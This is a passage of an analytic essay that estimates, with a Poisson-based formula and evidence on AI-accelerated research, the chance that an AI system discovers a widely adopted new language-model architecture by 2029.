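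Exact checking also prevents false proofs from passing by chance, however many a model tries. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model produced 372 results from about 4,000 open problems. This 9% success rate is not a problem when a checker can reject the failures. However, only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and OpenAI withdrew three of the 372 and repaired 14. Without a formal proof, evaluating a new result can take years, as Anthropic noted when it produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Even with a formal proof, someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim, as Szeider did for OpenAI's 3-SAT result.

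djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, wrote in December that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved in November. These results are strong evidence that AI can solve problems that defeated experts for decades, but solving a problem does not always take a new idea. Scientific American wrote that an AI proof from the summer of 2026, about covering networks with loops, required "surprisingly little in the way of new ideas" and mostly combined known methods. Epoch AI, which keeps a list of open problems for testing AI, declined to credit AI with one solution because the human and machine contributions were too hard to separate.

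The results from October look more inventive. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) credited OpenAI's papers with "clever new ideas". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer called two of the solutions "deeply creative", although both applied a technique from Sauer's own work. The model had used it on two problems that Sauer considered completely unrelated. People also found most of the major architectures by transferring a known technique to an unexpected place, so it seems reasonable to count such transfers as inventive here. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for exceptions.

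Weak tests are therefore a plausible reason that agents have found only small architectural improvements, which makes it harder to blame a lack of original ideas in AI. Architecture research also lacks the clear questions that mathematics has. It is clear what would count as settling a conjecture, but nobody knows whether an architecture much better than the Transformer exists.

Mathematicians also value ideas that would be useless in practice, whereas an architecture has to help at a size that someone can afford to train. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, by less than one part in a billion for any realistic input.

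Some parts of AI development resemble mathematics in that results can be checked quickly. A quarter of the 36 innovations Barnett examined needed almost no training computation, mostly because they were faster ways to carry out the same calculation, such as splitting a model's training across many chips. Developers can check that the answer is unchanged and time the new version in minutes. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini was one such improvement. AI agents will probably make large discoveries in this area earlier than in architecture, where a design can pass every small-scale test and still fail in a large model.

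## Forecasting an architecture breakthrough made by AI

If new default architectures keep appearing at the rate of the past 15 years, there is about a 37% chance of at least one in the next three years. Plausible assumptions put the chance that an AI system makes the decisive discovery anywhere from 2% to nearly 50%. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear what share of discoveries AI will make. There is now decent evidence that AI has sped up research at the leading companies, but much less evidence about the share of discoveries it will make.

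### Deriving the formula

Under the Poisson model, architectures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, and the record shows k of them in T years. A forecast for the next t years needs two more inputs. The multiplier m is how many times faster discoveries arrive than they did in the record, and p is the share of discoveries in which AI takes the decisive step. AI's discoveries then arrive at a rate of pmλ, and the expected number in the forecast period is λs, where

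s = p · m · t

The variable s is the number of years research would take, at its past speed, to make as many discoveries as AI makes in the forecast period. If research runs at three times its past speed for three years and AI makes half of the discoveries, s = 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.5.

If λ were known, the chance of no AI discovery would be e^(−λs). Since it is unknown, the forecast averages this chance over all possible rates and gives more weight to rates that fit the record. Each rate's weight is its prior weight, λ^(−1/2), times the Poisson probability of the record, which is proportional to λ^k e^(−λT). The average is

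∫ λ^(k−1/2) e^(−λ(T+s)) dλ / ∫ λ^(k−1/2) e^(−λT) dλ = (T/(T + s))^(k+1/2)

This follows because the integral of λ^(a−1) e^(−λb) over all positive λ is Γ(a)/b^a, and the Γ terms cancel. The chance of at least one AI discovery is therefore

P = 1 − (T/(T + p·m·t))^(k+1/2)

The prior λ^(−1/2) comes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a prior that gives the same answer whether people measure events per year or years per event. It adds half an imaginary event to the record. The choice of prior matters somewhat when k is only 2. With p = m = 1 and t = 3, the formula gives 37%. Treating the past rate of 2/15 as exact would give 33%, and adding a whole imaginary event would give 42%. Sevilla and Erdil's method adds a whole event but leaves AlexNet out of the count, which gives 31%.

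### Worked cases

For default replacements, k = 2 and T = 15. With p = m = 1 and t = 3, the formula gives 1 − (15/18)^2.5 = 1 − 0.634, or 37%. This is also the chance that anyone, human or machine, finds a new default if the past rate continues. For major innovations, k = 6, so the exponent is 6.5.

| Assumption | p | m | Default replacement within 3 years | Major innovation within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
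| Past rate, AI makes every discovery | 1 | 1 | 37% | 69% |
| Past rate, AI makes one in ten | 0.1 | 1 | 5% | 12% |
| Triple the past rate, AI makes half | 0.5 | 3 | 48% | 82% |

The two inputs are not independent, because people's own discoveries arrive at m(1 − p) times the past rate. In the table's last row this is 1.5, so people would have to make 50% more discoveries than before with AI's help, and AI would have to make just as many itself. If AI's discoveries were added to an unchanged human rate, m would equal 1/(1 − p). With p = 1/2, m would then be 2, and the chance of an AI-made default replacement would be 37% instead of 48%.

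#### The recognition delay

These figures include discoveries that the field has not yet recognised. If recognition takes d years, only discoveries made in the first t − d years are recognised in time, so s becomes p · m · (t − d). With a delay of one year, the chances in the table fall to 27%, 3% and 37% for a default replacement, and to 56%, 8% and 69% for a major innovation.

One year is optimistic, since the Transformer took up to three years to spread and sparse mixture of experts took eight.

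Subtracting the delay before recognition from the forecast period is about right for AI discoveries, because AI systems have published few designs that look likely to be recognized during that period. For human discoveries it would be a mistake. Some ideas from before the period would be recognized during it, making up for those that came too late to be recognized within it.

The delay matters even more if AI's contribution grows quickly. Suppose p · m is 0.1 in the first year, 0.5 in the second and 2 in the third. The total is s = 2.6, which gives AI a 33% chance of finding a new default architecture by the end of the period. With a one-year delay, only the first two years count, so s = 0.6 and the chance that the field has recognised such an architecture by then is 9%. Forecasters who agree about AI progress could therefore give different answers if some are forecasting discovery and others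 adoption.

#### Which input matters most

The next table starts from a middle case with p = 0.3, m = 1.5, t = 3 and a one-year delay. This gives a 14% chance of an AI-made default replacement and a 32% chance of an AI-made major innovation. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | Range | Default replacement | Major innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of discoveries made by AI (p) | 0.05 to 0.9 | 2% to 34% | 6% to 66% |
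| Multiplier on research speed (m) | 1 to 3 | 9% to 25% | 23% to 52% |
| Recognition delay (d) | 2 years to none | 7% to 19% | 17% to 43% |
| Past events (k) | 1 to 4, or 5 to 8 for major innovations | 8% to 23% | 27% to 39% |

The share p affects the forecast most only because it is the least certain input. The formula uses only the product of p and m, so doubling either has the same effect. Values of p from 0.05 to 0.9 are hard to rule out for the next three years, an 18-fold range, while the evidence on research speed spans about a threefold range. Disputes over which past architectures count affect the forecast about as much as the recognition delay does for default replacements, and less than it does for major innovations.

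### How much faster research has become

The best evidence on m comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

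The published part of the estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

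Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) notes that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, because much of the evidence comes from the newest internal models.

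#### From faster progress to faster discovery

The multiplier in the formula applies to discoveries, while METR measured how fast models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how to convert one to the other. Models improve because developers use more computation and find better methods. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four, and computation still adds one, better methods must now add three. Cotra estimates that finding better methods has sped up by roughly 2 to 3 times.

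Cotra then estimates how much AI must have helped researchers to produce this, using a simple model in which the rate of finding better methods is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of the computation available for experiments. In this model, finding methods three times as fast with the same computation takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra gets about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

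In the same model, m is sensitive to how much weight experiments get. With equal weights, 10 times the labour speeds up discovery by √10, or 3.2 times. If labour has a weight of only a quarter, the speedup is 10^0.25, or 1.8 times. Architecture research is probably closer to 1.8, since ideas that help only at scale need large tests. A middle value of 1.5 also allows for other developers, who may have sped up less than Anthropic. If each speedup leads to further speedups, as Cotra thinks could happen, the average over the next three years could be much higher.

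### Why faster research may not bring faster breakthroughs

METR's 80% is not an estimate of p. If AI writes all the code for a person who had the key idea, m rises but p stays at zero. An AI system could also find a new default architecture in a year when research was no faster than before.

The measured acceleration also applies to work that is easy to specify, and some steps towards a new architecture are hard to specify. Suppose half the time needed for a breakthrough goes to writing code and running small experiments, and the other half to choosing a direction and waiting for large training runs. If AI does the first half 10 times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, the total speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. Even if the first half took no time at all, the total speedup would be only 2 times.

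Faster progress can also come from sources other than architecture. Epoch AI compared trends in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, whose gains come from a training method. A benchmark index also can't distinguish many small improvements from one large one, so an AI system could raise the index by doubling the rate of small improvements without bringing the next large one any closer.

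#### Performance on research tasks

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents finished 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

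These figures give some support to the view that p is low today but rising rapidly. People chose and defined the tasks, and each took hours, while the discovery of the Transformer took months. But success doubled in seven months. OpenAI's figures are also a better guide to practical work than many benchmark trends. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 33 times those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times those measured inside Google. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the comparison depends on matching quite different kinds of task.

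METR's November update included more tasks that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describe these capabilities in the title as "getting harder to measure". In one test, METR's researchers graded AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) connects the pattern to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

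In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think changes in people and organisations, more than capabilities, will determine how quickly AI has its effects. If they are right, a forecaster should not apply METR's doubling trend directly to architecture breakthroughs.

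Architecture research, however, is only partly open-ended, because anyone can train two networks with the same amount of computation and compare their losses. Philosophical arguments can't be tested this way. The main difficulties are that reliable comparisons are expensive and there are a huge number of possible architectures to compare. Companies can reduce the first problem by spending more, so AI could improve at finding architectures sooner than at philosophy.

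#### What is known about AI's share

None of the architectures that most leading models use is known to have come from an AI system. This is weak evidence about the future, because AI systems capable of proposing one have existed for only a year or two. Three ideas published since 2024 have reached leading models: latent attention, gated attention and Kimi Delta Attention. No one has reported that an AI system came up with any of them. The Jeffreys prior adds half a case to both the AI and non-AI counts, so zero out of three gives an estimated AI share of (0 + ½)/(3 + 1), or about 13%.

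This estimate could reasonably be higher or lower. Agents in the speedruns and TasteVal produced no inventions, but neither did the people in TasteVal, and rapid progress in mathematics shows that AI can apply known techniques in unexpected places. A p of 0.3 is a judgement that assumes the share will grow over the next three years. Someone who expects fully automated research by 2028 should use a much higher number.

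### How much is left to find

The formula assumes that discoveries never run out, which matters when m is large. With m = 10 and p = 1, three years of research equal 30 years at the past pace, and the formula gives a 94% chance that an AI-made architecture replaces the default. If there is a 20% chance that no better architecture exists, at least for the available hardware, the estimate falls to about 75%.

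In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes describes two views of how much algorithmic improvement remains to be found. On the first, which Byrnes loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, people quickly get close to the best that a method can do with the data and hardware they have. Large gains then come only from a paradigm shift, which means doing something different instead of doing the same thing more efficiently. On the second view, every method has a huge number of possible improvements that would take thousands of person-years to find and would together multiply efficiency many times over.

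Byrnes favours the first view, and thinks it is supported by how little the core learning algorithm has improved since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Cutting waste on a particular set of chips can help a lot, but the gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's speed.

A small open model called nanochat offers a rough check. It matches GPT-2 on a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests, and its training costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of four factors:

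| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5 |

The factors in this split are guesses that happen to multiply to 600. They show that Byrnes's view is compatible with the saving, but they don't rule out a larger role for algorithms.

Some evidence also supports the second view. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun still find improvements of a percent or so, and Dario Amodei has claimed that companies regularly find compute multipliers. But much of the speedrun's progress came from importing published methods, so that progress is a better measure of how far the starting code lagged behind the literature than of how much remains undiscovered.

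If many small gains remain, agents that are good at tuning and combining existing methods can keep improving models for years without a breakthrough. If those methods soon reach their limit, the agents will quickly exhaust the small gains, and further progress will depend on rare breakthroughs. Companies would then have more reason to assign their agents to unusual architectures, which might raise the rate of breakthroughs. But an agent's record on small gains would be a poor guide to its success with unusual architectures.

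#### Progress at constant computation

Forethought notes a complication for both views, which is that past efficiency gains reflect larger training runs as well as new ideas. Using an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, it compares two estimates of the gain from 2017 to 2025. With the actual growth in training runs, the estimated gain is 21,400-fold, equivalent to doubling every 7 months. With training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, it is 155-fold, equivalent to doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer.

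This could lower a forecast of what AI researchers would achieve without more computation, since people found much less without it than the headline rate suggests. It could also raise the forecast, because if each increase in computation makes new useful ideas available, the number available at past levels is a weak guide to the number at the next. Forethought's example is that researchers with training runs of 10³² FLOPs might find many algorithms that were not available at 10²⁷.

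Forethought's argument means that m in the formula depends on computation as well as labour. The 15-year record comes from a period when training runs grew enormously. If that growth stopped, m could fall below 1 even with much faster researchers. If it continues, AI systems will be searching where nobody has looked. I would therefore widen the range for m in both directions rather than move its middle value.

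#### Altman's expectation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told students at Stanford in February 2026 that there is probably "another new architecture to find" that would be "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". Geoffrey Hinton has also said that more breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer are likely.

Altman's opinion carries some weight because he sees unpublished research, though OpenAI also benefits when people expect large advances. He gave no date and did not say whether a person or an AI system would find such an architecture. His statement is only about whether one exists, so it bears on the 20% chance of an empty search and not on p. The size of the gain he expects is also vague, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

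### A sample forecasting question

A useful question has to say what counts as new, how widely the field must use it and what the AI system must have contributed. The Frankle–Rush wager left "Transformer-like" undefined, and the following question tries to avoid that problem:

*Will an architectural idea that an AI system discovered after December 5, 2026 be in use in most leading open-weight language models on December 31, 2029?*

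The question resolves Yes only if the idea meets all three criteria:

- Novelty: The first public description appears after December 5, 2026. The idea changes the routes that information takes through the network, or which parts of the network run. A new activation function, normalization method, optimizer, dataset or kernel does not count. A new combination of old parts counts if no earlier publication describes that combination.
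- Adoption: Judges take the 15 developers with the highest-ranked open-weight models on Chatbot Arena's text leaderboard and look at each developer's best one. At least eight of the 15 models use the idea, according to their code or technical reports.
- AI's role: Dated logs or a published account show that an AI system proposed the feature that sets the design apart from earlier ones. People may choose the goal, the baseline and the budget, and may test the result at scale. The idea does not count if a person described the feature to the system first, or if the system only coded, tuned or tested it.

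Three judges with no stake in the outcome settle disputes by majority vote. If there is no public evidence about who proposed the idea, the question resolves No.

Past cases, judged without regard to their dates, show how these rules would work. Swish would fail because it is an activation function, and it would also fail the novelty test because the function already existed. Lion would fail because it is an optimizer, and CFDN, the memory design from the team of 16 agents, because it is a component change. The AIRA hybrids could pass the test of AI's role, since agents chose the arrangement of the layers, but few if any leading models use them. The Transformer would pass the novelty test despite its familiar parts, and it would have passed the adoption test within about three years.

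Hybrids like LFM2 are harder to judge because a search arranged their layers from components that people had defined. Under these rules, a hybrid would count if its arrangement was new and most leading models copied it, because the search would have supplied the distinguishing feature. Some forecasters will think this gives the machine too much credit, but the rules make clear how the question would resolve.

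Most leading models must adopt the idea, so a two-year delay is more realistic than one year. With that delay and k = 6, p = 0.3 and m = 1.5, the formula gives a starting estimate of about 17%. The requirement for public evidence lowers the chance, since companies often keep such details secret. The restriction to open models could also exclude an idea that spread first among closed ones. Faster progress in AI research would raise the chance, but mostly through discoveries in 2028 and 2029, which would have little time to spread. An estimate of 10% to 15% seems reasonable as of December 2026. With the same inputs, extending the deadline to the end of 2031 would raise the formula's result to about 43%.
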